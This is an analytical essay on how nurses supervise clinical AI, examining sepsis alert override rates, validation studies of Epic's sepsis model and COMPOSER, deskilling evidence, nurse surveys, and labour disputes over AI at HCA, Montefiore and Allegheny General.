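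The layout of an alert can cause similar confusion. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they could not look through a patient's record without first closing Epic's sepsis alert, so a clinician who closes it to check on the patient may appear in the log as having dismissed it. Clinicians also dismissed the alert for other reasons that do not mean it was wrong: the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, they were not on the patient's main team, or they were in the middle of something urgent.

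Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* reports that nurses on an obstetric unit acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts in 2019 and 2020. In 52% of cases, they responded that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way, so the alert probably added little. In another 28%, they chose "will notify MD", which records only an intention, and a nurse may have to attend to another patient before making the call.

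Repeated alerts can make nurses look less responsive than they are. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that sepsis alerts in intensive care at Mott Children's Hospital appeared more than twice as often as desirable, and often after staff had already recognised the sepsis. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. Some follow-up alerts appeared only because the nurse had not completed a screening form in the way that stops further alerts.

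Response times are easier to interpret when the problem has a clear end. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* describes a hospital system that alerts the nurse when an intravenous drip runs too far from its set rate and records how long the nurse takes to resolve the problem. A ten-second response to a sepsis alert, by contrast, could mean that the nurse went straight to the patient or that the nurse cleared the screen to get on with something else.

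Alert logs also leave out patients who had no alert. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that common early warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of deteriorations. To find the missed cases, a hospital has to start with the patients who got worse and check whether each had an earlier alert.

### The Epic sepsis model in 1,000 hospital stays

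To judge whether its nurses override alerts too often, a hospital has to know how many alerts were right. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) calculated this for the first version of Epic's model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.

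| | All 38,455 stays | Per 1,000 stays (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, with an alert | 843 | 22 |
| Sepsis, no alert | 1,709 | 44 |
| No sepsis, but an alert | 6,128 | 159 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 29,775 | 774 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

Nurses who judged all of these alerts correctly would still dismiss 159 of 181 per 1,000 stays, an override rate of 88%. If managers told them to accept half of the alerts to lower that rate, they would have to act on alerts for about 69 patients who did not have sepsis. Acting on a sepsis alert can mean giving antibiotics or intravenous fluids, and Adam Hart feared that the fluids would harm his patient.

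Many of the true alerts were for patients whom staff were already treating. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. That is about 5 patients per 1,000 stays, or one in 38 alerts. Some of the other true alerts might have led to slightly earlier treatment, but staff had not overlooked those patients.

Nurses can therefore reasonably dismiss most of these alerts, but only after a quick look. If each look takes five minutes (an assumed figure), 181 alerts take about 15 hours, or just over three hours for each of those 5 patients. Three hours of nursing time may be justified to catch a case of sepsis that staff had missed, but that time is taken from other patients and does nothing for the 44 patients with sepsis for whom no alert appeared.

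Epic's own analysis had made its sepsis model look better. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher attributed the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. He considered this imprecise but did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four American health systems. For a fair comparison, they set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

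| Per 1,000 visits | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 165 | 16 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 109 | 26 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 63 | 14 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 43 | 7 | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, whose positive predictive value at the same sensitivity was only 7% to 14%. Yet at least 74% of version 2's alerts were still false, so even a nurse who never made a mistake would override at least that share of them.

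The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's could get very different results. The counts also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

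More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 had version 2. The 2021 results may therefore still describe what some nurses see.

These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals, without adjustment to local patients. Counting each patient once, the researchers found about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, they found 24. The second ratio is closer to what a nurse experiences if the system alerts her to every high score.

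Hospitals can probably reduce interruptions by silencing repeat alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model became worse at identifying patients about to develop sepsis. The chance that it scored one of these patients above a patient not about to develop sepsis fell from 62% to 53%, and guessing would give 50%. The likely reason is that early false alarms silenced later alerts that were true.

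Whether an alert counts as right also depends on how researchers define sepsis, so a nurse's override could be correct under one definition and wrong under another. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently during 198,494 visits to nine hospitals. Between 1.2% and 2.9% of patients had sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. About 11% of alerts were right under the broadest definition and about 7% under the narrowest.

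Worse, a wrong override can remove the evidence that it was wrong. The four-system study counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert and nobody treats the patient for an infection, the data show no sepsis and the override looks right. A false alert may also count as a true one if the nurse reports it to a doctor who orders cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, and the patient's organs are failing for some other reason.

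### How nurses respond to sepsis alerts

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) has some of the most detailed records of nurses' responses. The researchers studied COMPOSER, a deep learning model that sends sepsis alerts to nurses, at two emergency departments in San Diego between December 2022 and April 2023. The departments chose nurses to receive the alerts because nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once.

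The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only about 6% without responding. In about 55% of cases they chose to notify a physician immediately, and the pattern stayed the same for all five months.

This is a better record than some nursing researchers expected. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* (Cato, McGrow and Rossetti, 2020), an article for nurse leaders, said that nurses tire of false sepsis alerts and eventually ignore them, but it gave no data. The nurses in San Diego each had fewer than two alerts a month, and COMPOSER withholds its prediction when a patient is too unlike the patients in its training data. Nurses who get several false alerts a shift may behave differently.

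The responses were also associated with large differences in how soon patients with sepsis got antibiotics. For an example patient, an 80-year-old man, the researchers' statistical model predicts 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify a physician, and 14.5 hours if she chose "no infection suspected". Since these patients did have sepsis, "no infection suspected" was a wrong override, and the difference of nearly seven hours is a rare estimate of how much such a mistake might delay treatment.

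This estimate is probably too high. A nurse may not suspect infection when the signs are faint, and a physician would be slow to treat such a patient whatever the nurse did. Patients whose treatment was already in progress when the alert appeared got antibiotics almost as quickly as those whose nurses said they would notify a physician. Much of the difference may therefore come from how obvious the sepsis was.

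The evidence on deaths has a similar weakness. Among patients with sepsis, 10.3% died before the alert was introduced and 9.5% afterwards. Boussina and colleagues credit the alert with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points because they forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without it. More than half of the claimed reduction therefore depends on a forecast rise that did not happen. The researchers had no comparison department over the same months, and they did not study the harm from antibiotics given to patients without sepsis.

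A much larger study of another sepsis system, TREWS, also compared patients by how staff responded. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it. Fast action may well have saved lives, but staff may also leave alerts unaddressed when a ward is overwhelmed, and patients there could do worse for other reasons.

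More recent work gives little reason to think that clinicians have come to value these alerts. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. Developers are trying to send fewer alerts. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, COMPOSER still alerts the nurse when its score is high. When the score is borderline, an LLM reviews the case, and the nurse gets an alert only if the LLM's output indicates a suspected bacterial infection and lists severe sepsis among the five most likely diagnoses. This should reduce false alerts, but it can also suppress a correct alert without the nurse knowing.

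Few studies look at whether staff act sooner. The review *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* counted 70 reported outcomes, of which only 7 were quicker reactions and 6 were lower mortality.

### Drafts that nurses edit or send unchanged

An AI-drafted message to a patient leaves a fuller record than an alert, because a computer can compare the draft with what the nurse sent. Research on drafts has mostly relied on other evidence. Strong and colleagues found that only 11 of the 140 studies in their review dealt with documentation and administrative work. In all 11, a professional had to review and sign off the AI's output. Nine gathered staff's views through interviews, observation or written comments, four compared the output with a correct answer, and three measured time objectively.

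The share of drafts that nurses send unchanged is as ambiguous as an override rate. A nurse who sends 90% of drafts unchanged may have excellent software or may have stopped reading them. Edits are also weak evidence of careful review, since a nurse can rewrite the greeting and miss a wrong dose. Physicians' edits to g-AMIE's work made its diagnoses worse more often than better.

A log can nevertheless set a lower limit on how many errors reached patients. Suppose a hospital checks a sample and finds that 26 of every 100 drafts contain a factual error, which is the low end of the range that Wang and colleagues found for clinical notes. If nurses send 85 of every 100 unchanged, they have edited only 15. Even if every edit removed an error, at least 11 faulty messages went out:

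faulty drafts sent unchanged ≥ share faulty + share unchanged − 100%

The true number is probably higher, because some edits will have gone to drafts that were already correct. Some errors will also be trivial, such as a wrong clinic name, so the hospital has to rate their seriousness separately.

The time a nurse spends on a draft also limits how much they can have checked. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 160-word draft takes 40 seconds to read, so a nurse who sends it after ten seconds can't have read it all. Even a nurse who spends 40 seconds and reads every word may not have compared the draft with the patient's chart, where an error would show.

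### Whether daily use erodes skill

Records of nurses working with AI can't show how well they would manage without it. The concern is *deskilling*, the loss of unassisted ability after regular work with an automated aid. The best-known evidence comes from doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began to use AI. Once AI was in routine use, the figure for colonoscopies without it was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

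The study compared one period with an earlier one, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall in detection. For example, once a clinic has AI, doctors may prefer to use it for riskier patients. Patients examined without it would then have fewer growths to find, and detection would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Detection could also fall if clinics became busier.

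Even if AI did cause the fall in detection rate, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to seeing a box around each growth and so search less carefully when the boxes are off. If so, a reminder or a few days of unaided work might restore the old rate, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. A follow-up of the same doctors could distinguish the two explanations.

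*Augmentation or erosion?*, whose searches ran until August 2026, still labels the finding a "signal", meaning that it rests on one study or a weak design. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026), written by two surgeons, cites a 2026 review by Heudel and colleagues that also found doctors performed worse after losing AI support. The colonoscopy result in that review may be the Polish one, so it may not be a replication. Vaishya and Vaish consider the pattern consistent with fading skill, but also argue that AI can improve learning if it gives trainees feedback on their own judgements.

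The possible loss also has to be weighed against the gains from AI. AI prompts raised detection by about 14 percentage points in the trial of 685 patients and by about 9, from 20.3% to 29.1%, in another trial of 1,058. If prompts add 9 to 14 points when they are on, and having used them lowers detection by 6 points when they are off, a clinic finds more growths overall if it uses AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This assumes that results from different countries can be combined. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer, and the extra growths found in the first were mainly small.

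It isn't clear how far the finding applies to nurses. In a colonoscopy, the software marks the image the doctor is searching. A nurse with a risk score still has to look at the patient herself, so the score may weaken her skill less. A bedside sensor that takes the pulse might do more harm than a risk score, because it gives her fewer reasons to touch the patient. Hospitals could look for an effect by measuring how soon nurses call for help when the risk score is offline for maintenance, then comparing the system's first months with the same measure two years later.

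### Measuring whether supervision works

To estimate how many errors nurses correct and how many they introduce, a hospital can have independent reviewers judge a sample of agreements and a sample of overrides. Suppose the log contains 600 agreements and 200 overrides, and reviewers judge 50 of each. (The figures are invented.)

| | In the log | Judged | Judged wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole log |
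|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 600 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Overrides | 200 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The system made about 180 errors. Nurses accepted 60 of them and overrode the other 120, or about 67%. They also wrongly overrode 80 of its roughly 620 correct outputs, or 13%. Supervision therefore reduced the number of errors from about 180 to 140. If the hospital had reviewed only the overrides, it would have missed the 60 errors that nurses accepted.

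A sample of 50 overrides is too small to show whether more than half are wrong, which would mean that nurses add more errors than they correct by overriding the system. With 20 of 50 wrong, the true share could plausibly be between 28% and 54%. If reviewers judged 100 overrides and found the same share wrong, the upper end of that range would fall just below 50%.

The reviewers should see only what the nurse could have known at the time, and they should not know what she decided. Wong and colleagues describe physician chart review as the standard researchers use to check automated definitions of sepsis. That supports using reviewers to decide whether a patient had sepsis, but it does not show that they can judge whether a nurse was right to dismiss an alert. A hospital should therefore at least give some cases to two reviewers and see how often they agree.

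A hospital can test oversight more directly by seeding errors in real work, using the method of the wrong-advice experiments. It might remove an allergy from a drafted handover to see whether the nurse notices, then restore it before anyone relies on the summary. Seeding errors in drafts is safer than sending fake alerts, because a fake sepsis alert takes a nurse away from real patients. The test needs many errors to be precise, because a nurse who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

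Experiments support using planted errors to measure over-reliance during a prepared session, but they don't establish that nurses' scores predict how many real errors they will catch on a ward. Nurses who know the hospital is testing them may check more carefully, which would make the scores misleading but might also make patients safer.

The software already collects response times, and the studies of COMPOSER and TREWS link prompt action to better results. Those comparisons weren't randomized, so they don't validate speed as a measure of good supervision. Rewarding fast responses could also lead nurses to check less carefully before they click. Very short times are more useful because they can prove that nobody read a draft.

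Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" tests to check how well trainee surgeons work without AI. The trainee works out a diagnosis and plan alone, then sees the AI's answer and explains what it added and where it might be wrong. Vaishya and Vaish compare this with practice in aviation, where American regulators urge airlines to keep pilots practised in manual flying. Their article is an editorial and reports no results from surgeons who have taken such tests.

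A test of nurses' judgement could use the records of 20 past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, with the risk scores removed. The nurse would say which patients she would worry about and why. Written cases would miss what she notices at the bedside, so the test would cover only part of her judgement. The hospital would also have to run the test before switching the system on. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a nurse who later did badly had lost the skill or never had it.

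## What nurses report and what they have bargained for

A hospital's log can record that a nurse dismissed an alert, but not whether she was exhausted, distrusted the software or worried about what her manager would say. Researchers have to use surveys or interviews to find that out. These also have nurses as subjects, unlike most of the experiments.

### Alert fatigue and trust in Timișoara

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing software that gave patients colour-coded risk scores, reordered nurses' task lists by urgency and suggested text for notes. The survey described eight situations in which the software made a recommendation, and nurses rated how likely they would be to override it. A statistical analysis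 then sorted the nurses into three groups.

| Group | Share of nurses | Strain at work | Intention to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusting | 26.8% | Lowest | Lowest |
| Balanced trust | 41.0% | Middle | Middle |
| Resistant | 32.2% | Highest | Highest |

The analysis formed these groups from answers about alert fatigue, moral distress, mental workload, sleep, resilience and psychological safety, so the groups represent three levels of strain. Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can question decisions and admit mistakes without suffering for it. Clej and colleagues added the labels about trust afterwards, when they compared how willing each group was to override alerts.

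The labels also go beyond the evidence. Nobody recorded how often the alerts were right, so we can't tell whether the first group trusted them too much. If most alerts were right, a nurse who intended to follow most of them was relying on them appropriately. The "over-trusting" group even scored highest on a separate scale meant to measure balanced trust.

Alert fatigue had the strongest link with the intention to override. On a scale from 8 to 40, this intention averaged 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 24, so even nurses with high alert fatigue leaned towards accepting recommendations on average. The share who said they were likely to leave their job within a year was 13.4% in the low-fatigue group and 42.3% in the high-fatigue group.

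Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between alert fatigue and the intention to override. That part of the link was about three and a half times as strong among nurses who reported low psychological safety as among those who reported high psychological safety.

The nurses answered every question in one sitting, so the survey can't show what came first. Constant alerts may wear nurses down, and they may feel pressure to follow advice they think is wrong and start to dismiss it, unless their team lets them raise the problem openly. Or nurses who already distrust the software may find its alerts more tiring. A badly adjusted risk score may also produce so many false alerts on one ward that the nurses there are tired of them and right to dismiss them, in which case telling those nurses to trust the software more would make care worse.

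Some of the link may come from overlap between the survey questions. Nurses were asked, as part of the alert fatigue measure, whether they agreed that they dismissed alerts without fully reading them. The override questions also asked whether they would dismiss alerts, so nurses who agreed with the first would probably agree with the second.

The survey also measured what nurses said they would do, not what they did. In one scenario, a score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse says whether she would dismiss the alert and carry on with her plan. On a real shift, she might check on the patient first. Clej and colleagues had no logs to compare with the answers, and only 19.7% of the nurses had received any training on the tools. Many answers may therefore reflect a general attitude to AI more than experience with these alerts.

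### Interviews in six Egyptian hospitals

Nurses in intensive care units in Egypt were more positive. *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 210 nurses at six hospitals with 14 interviews. Thirteen of the 14 nurses interviewed said that AI tools supported their decisions, for example by confirming an assessment or reminding them of something they might have missed. One nurse said, "It helps, not decides". Ten mentioned AI's limits, such as its lack of empathy or the danger of depending on it, so at least nine did both.

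This is close to how professional bodies describe augmentation, but it doesn't show that the tools improved anyone's decisions. Alanazi and colleagues deliberately chose nurses with direct experience of AI tools, and nurses who avoid such tools might have answered differently. All the nurses interviewed were women. Some of their examples were probably not AI. One nurse praised an intravenous pump that had stopped a wrong dose, but an ordinary pump can do this with fixed limits.

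The larger survey doesn't settle the question. Its main analysis found no significant link between training in AI tools and how much necessary care nurses missed. A summary table in the same article contradicts this, giving a significant link in the opposite direction to the main estimate.

### How the union and AI Now found their participants

The best-known American figures come from National Nurses United, which surveyed its own members in 2024. Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research company, reports that 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Where software predicted patients' outcomes and risks, 40% said they could not change its scores to reflect their judgement.

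The union has an interest in these answers. It bargains with hospitals, campaigns for limits on patients per nurse, and is the parent of the union that led New York's strike in early 2026. That could affect which nurses respond, though it doesn't make their answers false. Suppose a union has 10,000 members and 2,000 of them are unhappy with some software. If 5% of the unhappy members and 1% of the others answer a survey, 100 of the 180 replies (56%) will be from unhappy nurses, although they make up 20% of the membership.

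The AI Now Institute's report of November 2026 used a different method, but its participants all came from the same union, National Nurses United. El Financiero reports that Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common the nurses' experiences are, or whether for-profit hospitals differ from others. Wells defends the method on the grounds that independent research on these tools is scarce.

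The AI Now Institute has its own agenda, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* criticises healthcare AI bills for neglecting labour issues and calls current regulation insufficient. AFT's *Healthcare workers must be vigilant about how AI is used* describes a speech in which Wells urged members of another union to scrutinise AI at work.

The survey and the AI Now report should therefore not count as independent confirmations. Wells and Park state that hospitals give nurses no guidance on who is responsible for a tool's errors, and they cite the union's press release on its survey and the Scientific American article as sources.

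A poll from outside the union points in a similar direction. The market-research firm Black Book polled 202 nurses in August 2026 and found that 48% were dissatisfied with how their hospitals had introduced AI. Even if the firm chose the nurses at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

Nurses are using AI more despite their dissatisfaction. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that the share who use it every day has doubled to 32%. They use it mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work.

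### Correcting AI text

In the Black Book poll, 55% of nurses said they spent more time checking or correcting AI output, and 63% said AI had added tasks without removing old ones. TechTarget also reports that 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. These figures fit the argument that checking can use up the time automation saves, but they are nurses' estimates, not timed measurements. Nurses may remember the time they spent repairing a bad summary more readily than the time good summaries saved them.

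Mills Rodrigo reports that significant portions of the union members surveyed also disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and summaries for the next shift. Disagreeing shows that a nurse was reading critically, which supervision requires, but someone would have to compare the summary with the patient's chart to find out whether she was right.

Nurses also have to make up for the failures of software that talks to patients. In the composite story that opens the AI Now report, an AI nurse on a wall screen is supposed to help discharge an older man but can't understand his accent. He throws a shoe at it and still doesn't know how to follow up with his specialists, so presumably a human nurse has to explain it again.

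### Who can override a system

Some of the sharpest complaints in AI Now's focus groups were about scheduling. The hospital chain HCA developed its scheduling program, Timpani, with the software company Palantir to forecast staffing needs 30 days ahead. Nurses said it had scheduled them for six shifts in a row, scheduled them on days they had asked to have off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift severely short of staff. Luke (a pseudonym), a psychiatric nurse in Missouri, said nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule. He said a team in Nashville controlled it, and he could reach them only through the app.

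HCA replies that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients need it. Both accounts could be accurate, because a manager may have the authority to change a schedule while a nurse on the ward doesn't know who that manager is. In that case, the manager's authority does little to help patients on a short-staffed night.

HCA also says its staff get 98% of their shift preferences. That figure doesn't show whether the unmet requests are spread evenly or fall repeatedly on the same people, and a schedule can meet most preferences and still put too few nurses on a shift. HCA dismissed the focus groups as the comments of 16 people affiliated with a union.

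National Nurses United has since surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani. According to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026), the union says the results show that the software makes understaffed shifts more likely. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota, said the software had created partial shifts that brought in extra staff at quiet times and left gaps at busy ones, so patients waited longer for tests and medicines. A hospital could check her account by comparing hourly staffing and waiting times before and after it introduced Timpani. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

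The union released its results during a campaign. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that the union represents more than 10,000 nurses at 20 HCA facilities and was starting contract talks at 18 of them. HCA has an equally clear interest in defending its program.

A risk score raises a different problem from a schedule, because a nurse who can't edit the score may still be free to act against it. The union's 40% figure therefore doesn't mean that 40% of those nurses have to obey the software. A hospital could leave the score unchanged, so that the next nurse can see what the model calculated, and display the first nurse's disagreement beside it.

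Formal permission to override AI is not enough if nurses are afraid to use it. In the Black Book poll, only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 56% said managers treated its output as objective even when it lacked context. About half said hospitals used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. If a nurse expects her manager to trust the software over her, following a wrong alert may be safer for her than dismissing it. The poll makes the psychological safety results from Timișoara more plausible but doesn't confirm them.

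The same poll found that 52% had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid negative flags. This could weaken a system such as CONCERN, which treats the timing of nurses' charting as a sign of worry.

### Who answers for an error

Some nurses don't know who is supervising whom. Alex, a nurse in Nevada, told AI Now that his hospital had replaced the staff who sat with patients at risk of falling. One remote worker, who he believed was in Oregon, now watched patients in five facilities on a screen, and Alex didn't know how many patients that worker was watching.

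If one of those patients falls while the remote worker is looking at another, the worker may have had too many patients to watch, the software may not have raised a warning, and the ward nurse may have assumed that someone was watching. A hospital could prevent some of this confusion by telling ward nurses how many patients the worker watches and who must respond to a warning.

### The New York strike and the Montefiore layoffs

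In January 2026, about 15,000 nurses went on strike at three New York hospital groups, Mount Sinai, NewYork-Presbyterian and Montefiore. Job automation was one of their concerns, and some carried signs that read "Ask for a real nurse". Bloomberg Law's *NewYork-Presbyterian Nurses Reach Tentative Deal to End Strike* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 NewYork-Presbyterian nurses reached a deal on 20 February, with a pay rise of more than 12%. The strike ended the next day, after 41 days. AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026) lists enforceable staffing standards, health benefits and protection from violence among the main terms.

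Thubron adds that the contract included safeguards against AI, but does not quote them. Their effect depends heavily on their wording. If the contract bans layoffs caused by AI, the union has to prove what caused a layoff. If it stops AI from replacing clinical judgement, the two sides can argue about which work is clinical. If it requires only consultation, the hospital might comply by holding a meeting.

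The 12 nurses in Montefiore's utilisation review department, which justified patients' care to insurers, had to start using Datavant's software when they came back from the strike. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for almost 40 years, told Truthdig that the nurses expected it to help only with the backlog from the strike. Once the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it. On 6 May a union representative told them that the hospital planned to eliminate all 12 posts. They received 45 days' notice, which Shuler considers improper, and lost their jobs in July.

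Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, said AI was replacing the nurses and that this violated the new contract. Joe Solmonese, a senior vice-president at Montefiore, called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson said Datavant's program was nonclinical and helped with paperwork, but did not say whether it used AI. Datavant describes it on its website as an AI platform.

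### Paperwork or clinical judgement

Utilisation review includes the clerical work of finding the right documents and sending them to the insurer, but someone also has to decide which facts in the record explain why the patient needs the care.

If an insurer asks why the surgical patient whose vital signs were all normal needs another night in hospital, a program that sends only his pulse, temperature and blood pressure will make him look ready to go home. A nurse who reads the notes may see that he is breathing faster than yesterday, looks pale and has stopped eating, and put those facts first. Although she has never met him and the immediate product of her work is paperwork, she is making a clinical judgement, because she is using records and professional knowledge to conclude what he needs.

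Shuler said the job often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning. She has just lost her post, so she may be stressing its hardest parts. If most cases were routine, software could reasonably take over most of the work. But even if only a tenth of the 12 nurses' work needed judgement, that would amount to more than one full-time post, and Montefiore removed all 12 posts.

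The hospital's description of the software doesn't resolve the union's complaint, because a hospital could use a program only for paperwork and still remove the people who made clinical judgements alongside that paperwork. Whether the judgement has been replaced depends on who now handles disputed cases. The hospital may have only moved it if another nurse or a physician handles them, but has removed it if the program's selection of records goes straight to the insurer.

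Montefiore could provide evidence by showing who does this work now and whether insurers refuse more claims than before. A rise in refusals would suggest that the nurses had contributed something the software does not. Refusals could also rise because insurers had become stricter, so a comparison with similar hospitals would help. The hospital's planning documents from before May might show the reason for the cuts, which is a separate question.

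### The contract in Pittsburgh

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract on 26 October 2026. Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026) reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, intended to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) also calls the guardrails a first, though New York's nurses had won AI safeguards eight months earlier.

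AI does not seem to have driven the dispute. Earlier that month, 99% of the nurses who voted had authorised a strike, and CBS News' *Allegheny General Hospital nurses vote to authorize strike, plan informational picket* (2026) lists their concerns as staffing, retention and benefits. The AI agreement is still relevant to staffing. Suppose a ratio limits each nurse to five patients, and the hospital buys software meant to save her an hour a shift. If the ratio holds, the hospital can't use that hour to give her a sixth patient, and she might be able to use it to check the software's work.

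A staffing ratio would not have helped the nurses at Montefiore, because utilisation reviewers have no patients assigned to them. The promise to protect clinical judgement might have helped, but only if both sides accepted that reading a record for an insurer is clinical work. Allegheny's nurses may face the same question if their hospital automates work away from the bedside. The description of the AI agreement comes from the union. The hospital's owner said it was extremely pleased with the contract and mentioned wages and benefits, but not AI.

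### What a nurse's account can prove

If Luke is right about his hospital, HCA can't say that every nurse can get a schedule changed, but his account doesn't show how often nurses have this problem. Even if AI Now had chosen its 16 nurses at random and eight had described the same problem, the true share could have been anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

The Montefiore case shows that a hospital can introduce software and remove a whole nursing department within months of signing a contract with AI safeguards. We can't conclude from it that such safeguards usually fail, because hospitals that quietly drop a plan to cut posts seldom make the news.

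Nurses are the best source on what they believe, and their beliefs can affect patients even when those beliefs are wrong. A nurse who wrongly thinks she is not allowed to override a score will follow it even when she disagrees with it. A hospital can correct that belief only if it knows about it, so it has a reason to survey its nurses, even though their answers won't show how accurate the software is.

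Surveys can also show where a hospital's other records are unreliable. In the Black Book poll, 33% of nurses said that AI had made them less willing to report a near miss, an error that someone caught before it harmed a patient. If they do report fewer, the hospital's count of near misses will fall after it introduces AI, and managers may conclude that care has become safer.
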